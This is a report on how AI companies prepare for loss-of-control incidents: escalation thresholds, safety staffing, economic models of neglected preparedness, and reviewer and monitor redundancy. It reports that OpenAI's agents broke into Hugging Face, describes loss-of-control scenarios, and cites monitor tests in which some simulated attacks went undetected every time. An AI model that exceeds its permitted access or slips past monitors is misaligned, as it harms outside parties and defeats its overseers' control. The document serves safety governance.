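Monitoring has since improved in at least one company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that one of its most capable models now reviews the work of its internal coding agents, including their reasoning and every call they make to other software, and alerts staff to actions that may break its security rules. OpenAI said the monitoring covers all "standard" deployments of these agents, a term that may exclude agents in training runs or unusual tests.

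Outsiders find it harder to establish who has the authority to act on an alarm. The same reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. They also urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

### Missing thresholds

An alarm is useful only if staff know how serious an event must be before they declare an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that developers' published frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain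 an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

If an agent used a password it found in a colleague's files and did not need for its task, one engineer might log this as a bug, another might report it to the security team, and a third might want to wake the chief executive. A usable threshold would be something the person on call can check within minutes, such as whether the agent has sent a command to any machine the company doesn't own.

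Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, which is why early escalation matters. They recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and test them with regular exercises. Their report came out in July 2025, three months after OpenAI lowered the priority of its drills.

OpenAI's 2026 survey answer mentions escalation thresholds, so the gap may have narrowed inside the company. Without seeing the thresholds, an outsider can't judge whether they are low enough to catch the agent on Saturday.

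A related gap exists in what companies tell governments. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether a written policy requires them to notify an outside authority when tests show that a model exceeds their own limit for acceptable risk, even if they will never release it. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Z.ai said it would notify a regulator, and Google DeepMind pointed to the information-sharing aim in its framework. If an agency first hears of a dangerous model during an emergency, it will spend the first hours learning what the model can do.

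### Attention goes to prevention

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that this neglect extends well beyond the companies. Researchers and regulators have done substantial work on testing, restrictions on use and compliance audits, and have begun to work on incident reporting, but there are still few proposals for coordinating a response in a crisis. Mengesha maps the literature and gives examples for each category but does not count publications, so this is an informed judgement.

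The assessments support that judgement. None of the 37 indicators in the 2026 Index is specifically about emergency plans or drills, and one of the survey's 35 questions was about them. In the July 2025 scoring sheet, escalation made up a quarter of the mark for decision-making, which was a quarter of the mark for risk governance, which was a quarter of the whole. Escalation therefore counted for about 1.6 per cent of a company's total, so a company that wanted a better grade would have had little reason to start there.

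Mengesha is most worried about decisions that involve several organisations. If a model causes trouble across a cloud provider's network, the developer, the provider and a government agency may each have a plan based on different assumptions about the other two. They will then have their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not specify which companies or what kind.

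Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for the same set of hypothetical scenarios. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would then do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. It could keep the filings confidential so that attackers could not exploit them. Companies might also put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Nobody has tried this, and the authority would need enough technical staff to recognise a bad plan.

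The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally, so Mengesha is now too generous in crediting existing frameworks with firm commitments to halt work when safeguards are missing. Google DeepMind changed "we would put on hold" in its framework to "may involve" putting work on hold, then removed the language altogether. Meta has replaced its rule to stop development at the critical level with one to "develop with mitigations".

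### Computing power, people and time

Staff accounts are a better source on what safety teams receive. The best known is from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, a group researching how to control AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on the social network X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring and preparedness among the neglected subjects. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that there was a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

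OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

The promise was smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power tripled every year (a rate invented for illustration), 20 per cent of what it had in 2023 would be less than 1 per cent of what it had in 2026 (0.20 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.007). The promise also set no yearly minimum, so a manager could refuse any single request without breaking it. Superalignment's research was aimed at preventing failures, but an emergency drill can be refused in the same way when it competes with a product team for people's time.

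In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had recently been given days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its methods. Both accounts could be true, since automation saves time on existing tests. But it helps less in finding unexpected dangers, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

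A year later, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their safety evaluations only after many teams at the company had started using the model. Those tests came too late to guard against an agent that can do damage from inside the company's network.

OpenAI has also had trouble keeping a leader for its preparedness work. In late December 2025, it was advertising for a head of preparedness at a salary of $550,000 plus equity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). OpenAI had reassigned the previous head, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024. Two senior executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, then oversaw the work until Weng left and Quiñonero Candela moved to lead recruiting, which left the role without a dedicated permanent head.

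The team responsible for safety drills thus lost its leader about halfway through the 16 months for which OpenAI recommended them. The turnover may have led OpenAI to give drills a lower priority, since a recurring task that nobody outside the team asks for is easily dropped when the leader changes, but the timing doesn't prove this. The salary suggests that OpenAI was willing to pay for the role. The advertised duties were mainly to develop threat models, run evaluations and set risk thresholds. This work is mostly preventive, so even a new leader might not have restored the drills.

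Few companies publish figures that would let outsiders track the resources they give to safety. The Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff work mainly on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't give their sizes. OpenAI also said it was still implementing its safety framework, describing the work as "in progress" about a year after publishing the current version. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs but didn't list what remained, and Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own. The companies were assessing themselves, so OpenAI may simply have been the most candid.

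### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave a company and criticise it are not a random sample of its staff, since satisfied employees rarely contact journalists. Ten public critics could come from a company where 100 people are worried and one in ten speaks, or from one where 20 are worried and half speak. A journalist who hears from all ten can't tell how many others are worried. A safety researcher whose project lost out to others for computing power may also overestimate how much the whole company neglects safety.

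Legal and financial pressures also keep critics quiet. In 2024, OpenAI faced a public dispute over agreements under which departing staff could lose their equity if they criticised the company. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. A lack of complaints is therefore hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic, which renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024. That finding is somewhat more reassuring than the same finding would be at a company that enforces such clauses.

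None of the staff disputes that the institute lists for 2026 is about emergency planning. In one, an engineer claims that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work, and Google disputes his claim. In another, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as its reason, and the executive has called that allegation false. An unrehearsed response plan is a much less dramatic grievance, and an employee might raise it with a manager a couple of times before returning to work that has a deadline.

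Staff at four companies have a formal way to escalate their concerns. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta full marks for protecting people who report inadequate risk management. It gave all nine companies zero for tracking how well their reporting systems work, including how many reports they receive and what happens to them. The public would have no way to know if engineers had complained that nobody had practised for a theft of model weights.

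The assessors have their own biases. The institute organised an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed it. Another is whether the company answered the survey. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or ignoring it, though the reviewers are independent and decide how much weight to give each indicator.

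Secrecy affects every assessment. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that companies rarely disclose enough for it to judge such things as their spending on protecting model weights. A company therefore gets no credit for excellent drills it holds in private, and may get credit for drills it has never held if it describes its procedures well.

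## Models of why preparation is put off

Everyone at an AI company can agree that staff should rehearse an emergency, and the rehearsal may still never happen. Economists, management researchers and sociologists have described several ways this happens. Their evidence comes mostly from factories, elections and spaceflight, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

### Urgent work first

In the simplest model, staff do all the work that has a deadline and spend the remaining time on everything else. Suppose urgent work fills 80 per cent of a team's time, leaving 20 per cent for work such as the incident response plan (all figures here are invented). If urgent work grows to 95 per cent, only 5 per cent remains. An increase of less than a fifth in urgent work has cut the time for everything else by three-quarters.

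If a preparation task needs *s* hours and urgent work takes a share *u* of the week, the task takes about *s*/(1 − *u*) working hours to finish. A plan that needs 40 hours of one engineer's time takes five weeks when *u* is 80 per cent and 20 weeks when it is 95 per cent. At 100 per cent, the engineer never finishes it. These estimates are optimistic, because training, documentation and other work without a deadline also take up the leftover time.

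An exercise is harder to fit in than writing a document because several people must be free at once. If it needs four people, and each is free at random for 20 per cent of working hours, all four are free together in one hour out of 625, or about once every four months. If each is free for 5 per cent, they are all free in one hour out of 160,000, or about once in 80 years of work. In practice they would set a date, but the exercise would then have a deadline and no longer be left for spare time.

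In this model, the response plan waits even though nobody is careless. It would wait even if the whole team considered it more important than half of their urgent tasks. The model is too strict, since managers sometimes let a deadline slip. It may also underestimate the delay, because a team with spare time tends to get new urgent work, and experiments suggest that people favour urgent tasks even when other tasks pay better.

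### Who gets the credit

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a failure has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. A preparedness programme costs $5 million a year and would cut the loss by a tenth, or $1 billion. The programme saves an expected 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million a year, four times what it costs.

A manager who stays in the post for two years has a 96 per cent chance of never seeing the programme used (0.98² ≈ 0.96). In that case, she has spent $10 million with no visible benefit. In the other 4 per cent of cases, the company loses $9 billion instead of $10 billion, and she has to convince an angry board that the loss would have been larger without the programme.

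A programme that saves society more than it costs may still lose the company money. If outsiders bear 80 per cent of the loss, the programme saves the company only $4 million a year, which is less than it costs. Shareholders would then be right, on purely financial grounds, to refuse it.

Bonuses and promotions can strengthen the manager's reasons to neglect the programme. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides her attention between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. With two tasks, her pay is

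*w* = *β* + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂

where *β* is a fixed wage, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are her measured results, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the rates the employer pays for them. The measurements contain some luck. The employee dislikes risk, so the employer has to pay her extra to accept a high rate on an unreliable measure. In the version that matters here, her effort costs her the same whichever task she spends it on, so a higher rate for one task draws attention away from the other.

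Suppose the first task is shipping features and the second is preparing for an emergency. The company can count features but can hardly measure readiness for an event that hasn't happened, so *α*₂ is close to zero. Raising *α*₁ produces more features and less readiness. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus, even though one task is easy to measure. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it. Their own example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

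If AI companies promote people for successful launches and not for well-run exercises, the effect is similar to paying engineers by the feature, which they don't usually do.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but that preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. They compared county votes in five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with federal spending on relief and preparedness, controlling for lasting differences between counties, national swings and disaster damage. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote. They estimated that the party gained one vote for about every $27,000 of relief.

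Voters ignored preparedness spending, even though it was a better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The $15 figure is weaker support for incident response plans than it looks. Much of what Healy and Malhotra counted as preparedness was flood control and similar work, which is closer to prevention as defined earlier. They found no clear extra reduction in damage from spending on emergency response, such as firefighter training. However, they measured damage to property and crops, and a faster response may mainly save lives.

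It isn't clear why voters behave this way. They gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the delay before preparedness pays off doesn't seem to be the reason. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, which suggests that people reward direct payments more readily than public services. Almost no preparedness spending is paid to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether voters would reward it if it were.

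Other researchers think politicians have misread the public. Legislators typically assume that voters prefer help after a disaster, but they could win support by funding preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor. Both findings may be correct, since a voter can favour flood defences without knowing which president paid for them.

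Interest in preparedness also fades quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and flood walls among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions weren't identical, but the fall is too large for the difference in wording to explain much of it.

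### The capability trap

Putting work off can also create more urgent work. Repenning and Sterman (2001) called this pattern the capability trap in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, which drew on more than a dozen detailed case studies of companies in industries such as oil, chemicals, cars and telecommunications.

In their model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and its capability, meaning its output per hour. Maintenance, training and better methods build capability slowly, and it declines without them. When a team falls behind its target, its managers usually press people to work harder. Staff first give up their breaks and evenings. After that, they can only find more hours by cutting maintenance and improvement. Output rises at once because capability takes time to fall. When capability does fall, the team slips behind again and the managers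 apply more pressure.

An invented example shows how long the false gain can last. A team spends 30 hours a week on output and 10 on upkeep, then moves all 40 to output. Output immediately rises by a third. Without upkeep, capability shrinks by 5 per cent a month, so output drops below its old level in the seventh month. Over the first year, the team produces about 2 per cent more than it would have with upkeep. A manager whose boss judges her on annual results therefore looks successful, and her successor inherits a team that produces much less per hour.

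Managers often draw the wrong lesson from this. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager pressures each worker for six more productive hours a week. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and quietly take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six extra hours' worth of work, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and believes the pressure was three times as effective as it was. When capability falls months later, she is likely to blame the staff again.

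Companies in the trap also tend to promote people who rescue failing projects. Those people become senior managers and favour others like themselves. The article's title comes from an engineer at a car company who was complaining about this.

One of the article's main cases is the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. Its mechanics were too busy with breakdowns to prevent them. A Du Pont team built a simulation game in which staff ran a plant and saw the effects of neglected maintenance within hours. Plants that adopted the programme cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20 per cent, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7 per cent.

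At an oil refinery that BP ran in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months of a similar programme before the benefits arrived. One team there stopped the refinery from burning off surplus butane, which members of the team had known how to do for eight years. The work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

These results are impressive, but nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, and the ones that joined may have had better managers. Neglect is also easier to notice at a refinery, where pumps break, than in an AI company's response plan, which doesn't slow anyone down until the emergency. The company can let the plan decay for years without the fall in output that might eventually prompt a refinery manager to act. The capability trap fits the supporting work better. If engineers skip documentation and leave noisy alarms unfixed,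 they soon spend more of each week investigating false alerts and have less time to fix the alarms.

### Drift towards the boundary

The same pressures can weaken a precaution that a company already has. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in work summarised in Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, argued that people never follow rules exactly. He said they adapt the rules to get the job done, and most of the time nothing goes wrong.

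*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes daily work as moving within three limits. The company fails if costs go too high, staff can't cope if the workload goes too high, and there is an accident if precautions become too thin. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to reduce their workload, and both tend to move work towards an accident. Costs and workload are visible every day, but people may not know where the safety limit is until they have crossed it.

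A rule can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. For example, a company may let whoever is on call stop any run that appears to touch outside systems. One night an engineer stops a run because of an alert that turns out to be false. The next engineer checks with a colleague first, which seems reasonable. Someone then adds a few harmless addresses to a list that the alarm ignores, and the list grows. After a year the written rule is unchanged, but everyone understands it to mean "ask around first".

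*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of this process, in which pressure for better performance moves an organisation towards a very high risk of catastrophe. The simulation starts from Rasmussen's assumptions, so the result shows that his account is coherent but is only weak evidence that real organisations behave this way.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints between segments, but on several flights the gas damaged the seals. Engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. In January 1986, on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed and the seven people aboard Challenger died. Vaughan called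 the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly accept a departure from the standard until it becomes the standard. She thought that NASA's managers had followed their own rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives, but that their definition of acceptable risk had shifted a little at a time.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch, but this was weak evidence that it was safe. If every flight had carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 79 per cent (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79). An AI company that has ignored 24 strange alerts without harm has similarly weak evidence that ignoring them is safe.

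### The price of an hour in a race

NASA wasn't racing a rival to launch Challenger, so competition isn't necessary for this kind of failure. Competition does make preparation more expensive.

Suppose a live drill would take 50 engineers away from a launch for one week, or 2,000 hours of work. At $100 an hour, their wages come to $200,000. Suppose also that whichever of two companies launches first will earn an extra $500 million, and that a week's delay lowers a company's chance of being first by 5 percentage points. The expected cost of the delay is then $25 million, which raises the cost of each engineer-hour from $100 to $12,600. These numbers are invented, but delay is the main cost of a drill whenever being first is worth much more than the wages.

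If both companies hold a drill that week, neither gains on the other and the price falls back to about $100 an hour. Both might prefer this, but each is better off if only its rival stops for a drill. Anthropic's current commitments to delay fit this model, since they depend on where its rivals stand.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed a more general version in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about how far along everyone is. The last finding suggests that openness alone may not make companies more careful. Their model has a single winner and a single choice about safety, while real companies can release competing products and keep improving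 their safeguards.

A drill costs this much only if it delays the launch. Security staff who aren't involved in the launch can write a response plan without delaying it, so the plan costs only their wages. Competition is therefore a better excuse for skipping a company-wide drill than for having no plan.

### When neglect is rational

Some neglect might be good judgement. A manager could argue that the probabilities are guesses, that the money would be better spent on prevention, and that no plan would help against the worst failures. Each argument has some merit.

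Nobody can establish whether a failure has a yearly chance of 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent, but a decision doesn't always need an accurate figure. The invented programme costs $5 million a year and would save $1 billion if the failure happened, so a manager only has to judge whether the yearly chance is above or below the break-even point of 0.5 per cent. The assumption that the programme cuts the loss by a tenth is harder to defend. If it cuts the loss by only 1 per cent, the break-even chance rises to 5 per cent, and at a 2 per cent chance the programme costs more than it would be expected to save. An inexpensive exercise can make the estimate of the programme's effect less uncertain. If the team takes six hours to find someone willing to stop a run, it has learned roughly how much time a better plan could save.

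People who argue for prevention are often right that it should come first. If another $5 million a year would halve the yearly chance of failure, from 2 to 1 per cent, it would save an expected $100 million a year, five times as much as the preparedness programme, and the company should pay for it. But the preparedness programme would then still save an expected $10 million a year, twice its cost. It would stop being worthwhile only if prevention brought the yearly chance below 0.5 per cent, and the company would need good evidence that it had done so. A company that keeps its model weights on a poorly secured server should fix the server before it rehearses a theft, but securing the server doesn't by itself make the rehearsal unnecessary.

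*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the clearest basis for the argument about the worst failures. It adopts a definition of loss of control in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". People need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover if regaining control is possible, but a response plan is useless by definition if it is not. Someone who thinks most of the danger lies in the impossible cases could reasonably put nearly all their effort into prevention.

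Gruetzemacher himself concludes instead that work done in advance can move some cases from impossible to extremely costly. For example, robots could require regular authorisation from equipment that people control, enforced in hardware so that software can't override it. Power stations could keep a physical way to shut down quickly that no cyberattack can disable. He doesn't estimate how many cases such measures would move, and he acknowledges that even listing the necessary conditions would take a large effort by experts.

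One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios is a short period in which a capable system has escaped control but still depends on computers that people can identify and switch off. A company that spends this period looking for the right manager may lose the chance to regain control, when acting sooner might have limited the harm to a damaging but recoverable incident. Nobody will know at the outset whether an incident is recoverable, so the possibility that it isn't is partly a reason to respond faster. The incident in the Saturday example falls far short of either category, as do most incidents a company is likely to face.

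Even if half of all failures are beyond help, the invented programme saves $10 million a year instead of $20 million, which is still twice its cost. The argument can justify a smaller budget for preparedness, but more than three-quarters of failures would have to be beyond help to justify spending nothing.

One can tell whether a company skipped a drill deliberately by asking who decided against it, what the company chose to do instead and when it will reconsider. Nobody will be able to answer if the drill was merely put off every month.

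### Remedies

Each model points to a different remedy, and none of them is free.

| Why the work waits | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent work always goes first | Reserve staff hours for preparation, and book exercises as fixed appointments | Some work with a deadline will be late |
| Managers get no credit for it | Give readiness to people who have no launch targets, and weaken launch bonuses for anyone who must do both | A separate team may lack the authority to interrupt a launch |
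| Cutting upkeep raises output at first | Protect upkeep while output dips, and put the hours it saves back into more upkeep | Results get worse before they get better |
| Small exceptions become normal | Write triggers in advance, give every exception an expiry date, and have outsiders review them | Staff will stop more runs for false alarms |
| Delay helps a rival | Put the same duty and date on every competitor | Laws take years, and some rivals may be outside their reach |

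Reserving time for preparation works only if managers deal with any shortfall it creates. If urgent work fills 95 per cent of the week and the company reserves 10 per cent for preparation, the team is 5 per cent short. A manager must then hire someone, drop a task or let a deadline slip. If she does none of these, the team will spend the reserved hours on urgent work the first time a launch runs late.

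Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weaker ones. At an AI company, this would mean giving preparation to a small readiness team on fixed pay. That team could write the plan and maintain the alarms, but it couldn't rehearse on behalf of the engineers and executives who would have to act, so the company would also have to reserve time for them to rehearse.

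A public deadline addresses the problem of urgency more directly, by making important work urgent. Anthropic's roadmap is an attempt at this. Under the multitask model, staff might meet such a deadline with an easy exercise because outsiders can measure whether the work is on time but not how good it is. A company can reduce that risk by publishing a result that is harder to fake, such as how long the on-call engineer took to stop a test run in an unannounced drill.

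## What second approvals and backup decision-makers add

Most of these remedies need somebody who can say no, such as an engineer who can stop a run or an executive who can hold back a launch. A company that relies on one such person is unprotected whenever that person is mistaken or can't be reached. Adding people can help with both problems, but how much it helps depends on the rule they act under and on whether they all make the same mistakes.

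### Three reviewers

Suppose three people review every launch. Each misses the danger in 10 per cent of dangerous launches and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe ones (invented figures). Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one reviewer's error doesn't make another's more likely.

Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 10 per cent of dangerous launches and 10 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If any one reviewer can stop a launch, a dangerous one passes only when all three miss the danger, which happens 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³ = 0.001). But a safe launch then needs three approvals, and 27.1 per cent of safe launches don't get them (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). If all three must agree to stop a launch, 27.1 per cent of dangerous launches pass and the reviewers block only 0.1 per cent of safe ones. A majority vote lowers both error rates to 2.8 per cent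 (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028), compared with 10 per cent for a single reviewer.

Whether a veto is better than a majority vote depends largely on the cost of a false objection. Suppose one launch in 100 is dangerous and would cost $10 billion. If a false objection delays a safe launch by a week and costs $25 million, the expected cost per launch is $6.8 million with a veto and $3.5 million with a majority vote. If staff can settle the objection in a day, at a cost of $5 million, the expected cost falls to $1.4 million with a veto and $2.9 million with a majority vote. A company that gives every reviewer a veto therefore has a strong reason to resolve objections quickly.

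The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it. In a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator rejects can go to another, so one approval is enough. If each of two evaluators approves a project with probability *p*, the project's chance of approval is *p*² in a hierarchy and 2*p* − *p*² in a polyarchy. The difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never negative, so a polyarchy approves more good projects and more bad ones. With two reviewers as accurate as the three above, a hierarchy approves 81 per cent of safe launches and 1 per cent of dangerous ones, while a polyarchy approves 99 per cent and 19 per cent.

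A polyarchy suits start-ups, where a bad project loses its investors' money and a good one can pay for many failures. A launch that might cause a rare severe failure usually brings a moderate gain and occasionally an enormous loss, which favours a hierarchy. But no company can choose the arrangement for its whole industry. Sah and Stiglitz likened markets to polyarchies, and the comparison fits competing AI developers. If five companies each had an equally dangerous model and an independent 2 per cent chance of missing the danger and releasing it, the chance of at least one release would be about 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096).

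### When reviewers share a mistake

Now suppose a fifth of each reviewer's misses come from a briefing that all three read and that leaves out the danger. In 2 per cent of dangerous launches, all three miss the danger because of the briefing, and any additional reviewers who relied on it would miss the danger too. The other misses are still independent, so launches that all three miss for separate reasons add only about 0.05 percentage points. If any one reviewer can stop a launch, the miss rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent, although no reviewer is less accurate than before.

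| Rule | Dangerous launches that pass, independent reviewers | Dangerous launches that pass, shared briefing | Safe launches blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three can stop it | 0.1% | 2.1% | 27.1% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to stop it | 27.1% | 24.1% | 0.1% |

Without the shared briefing, the veto lets through one twenty-eighth as many dangerous launches as the majority vote. With the briefing, that fraction rises to about half, and the veto still blocks almost ten times as many safe launches as the majority vote does.

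This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness. Nuclear engineers estimate it with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that also disable its backups. They can base that share on records of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for launch reviews. The share could be well above a fifth for the most severe failures, since every reviewer will miss a danger that nobody has imagined.

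Giving reviewers different evidence can help more than adding another good reviewer. Suppose the company replaces the third reviewer with someone who works from her own tests and the raw logs but misses 30 per cent of dangerous launches, three times her predecessor's rate. The miss rate under the veto still falls from about 2 per cent to about 0.8 per cent.

Automated monitors can also make the same mistakes as each other. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time, so an average trial caught at least 23 per cent. If the misses had been independent, ten trials would have left at most about three attacks undetected. Some attacks were evidently hard for this monitoring to detect, and repeating the trial did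 little to help.

Another weakness of monitors arranged in a sequence is that an alarm reaches a person only if every stage passes it on, as under the rule that all reviewers must agree to stop a launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that watch a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to more sophisticated automated investigators, which can alert staff. This saves computing power because the investigators, which use more of it, examine only a few cases. But if three independent stages each missed 10 per cent of real problems, together they would miss 27.1 per cent. OpenAI can offset this by making the first detectors very sensitive and letting later stages discard the false alarms.

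### Reaching someone in time

An accurate decision-maker is no help if nobody can reach her. Suppose the only person who may stop a run answers in time in 80 per cent of emergencies. Adding an equally reachable deputy with the same powers raises the chance that at least one of them answers in time to 96 per cent, and adding a second raises it to 99.2 per cent (1 − 0.2³ = 0.992). These figures assume that each person can act alone and that their absences are independent.

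Second approvals have the opposite effect. If two of the three people must agree to stop the run, at least two are reachable only 89.6 per cent of the time. If all three must agree, they are all reachable only 51.2 per cent of the time. A company that requires the same signatures for an emergency stop as for a launch will often find that nobody is entitled to act. It could let any one of the three stop a run and require two to restart it, since a restart can usually wait.

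Absences can have common causes too. All three people may be at the same conference, or may rely on a chat system that the response team has just shut down. If a fifth of each person's absences come from such a shared cause, the chance of reaching at least one of the three falls from 99.2 to 95.6 per cent. Adding a deputy in another city with a separate way to receive alarms would help more than adding a fourth person who attends the same conference.

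Companies sometimes improve their alerting only after an incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in an attack that began on a Saturday in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists better alerting among the company's repairs, so that a serious signal now reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

### How redundancy can backfire

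The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents with nuclear weapons, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make an organisation less safe. He wrote that a backup can create a new way for a disaster to happen, people can shirk because they expect someone else to check, and an organisation that feels safer can take bigger risks.

Sagan's earlier book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives an example of the first. In January 1968, a US bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. It was there to watch the early-warning radar, as a backup in case the radar lost contact with headquarters. Sagan argued that if the bomber had hit the radar station, commanders might have taken the loss as the start of a Soviet attack. An AI company takes a similar risk when it gives more people emergency access to its most sensitive systems.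 If each person has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a thief or falling for a fraud, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent with five people and 18 per cent with 20.

Shirking alone would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of extra reviewers. Suppose three independent reviewers with vetoes relax, and each misses 30 per cent of dangerous launches instead of 10. Then 2.7 per cent of those launches pass, up from 0.1 per cent but still fewer than the 10 per cent that one careful reviewer would miss. The three do worse than one careful reviewer only if each misses more than about 46 per cent. But reviewers who shirk probably also stop being independent, because the easiest way to save effort is to copy a colleague's conclusion.

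The third danger, which Sagan called overcompensation, is that people take more risks because they trust the backup. The shuttle Challenger's rocket joints each had a second rubber seal, which made damage to the first seem more acceptable. Similarly, if an AI company's reviews cut the share of dangerous launches that pass from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but its managers are so reassured that they attempt five times as many, the same number will pass as before.

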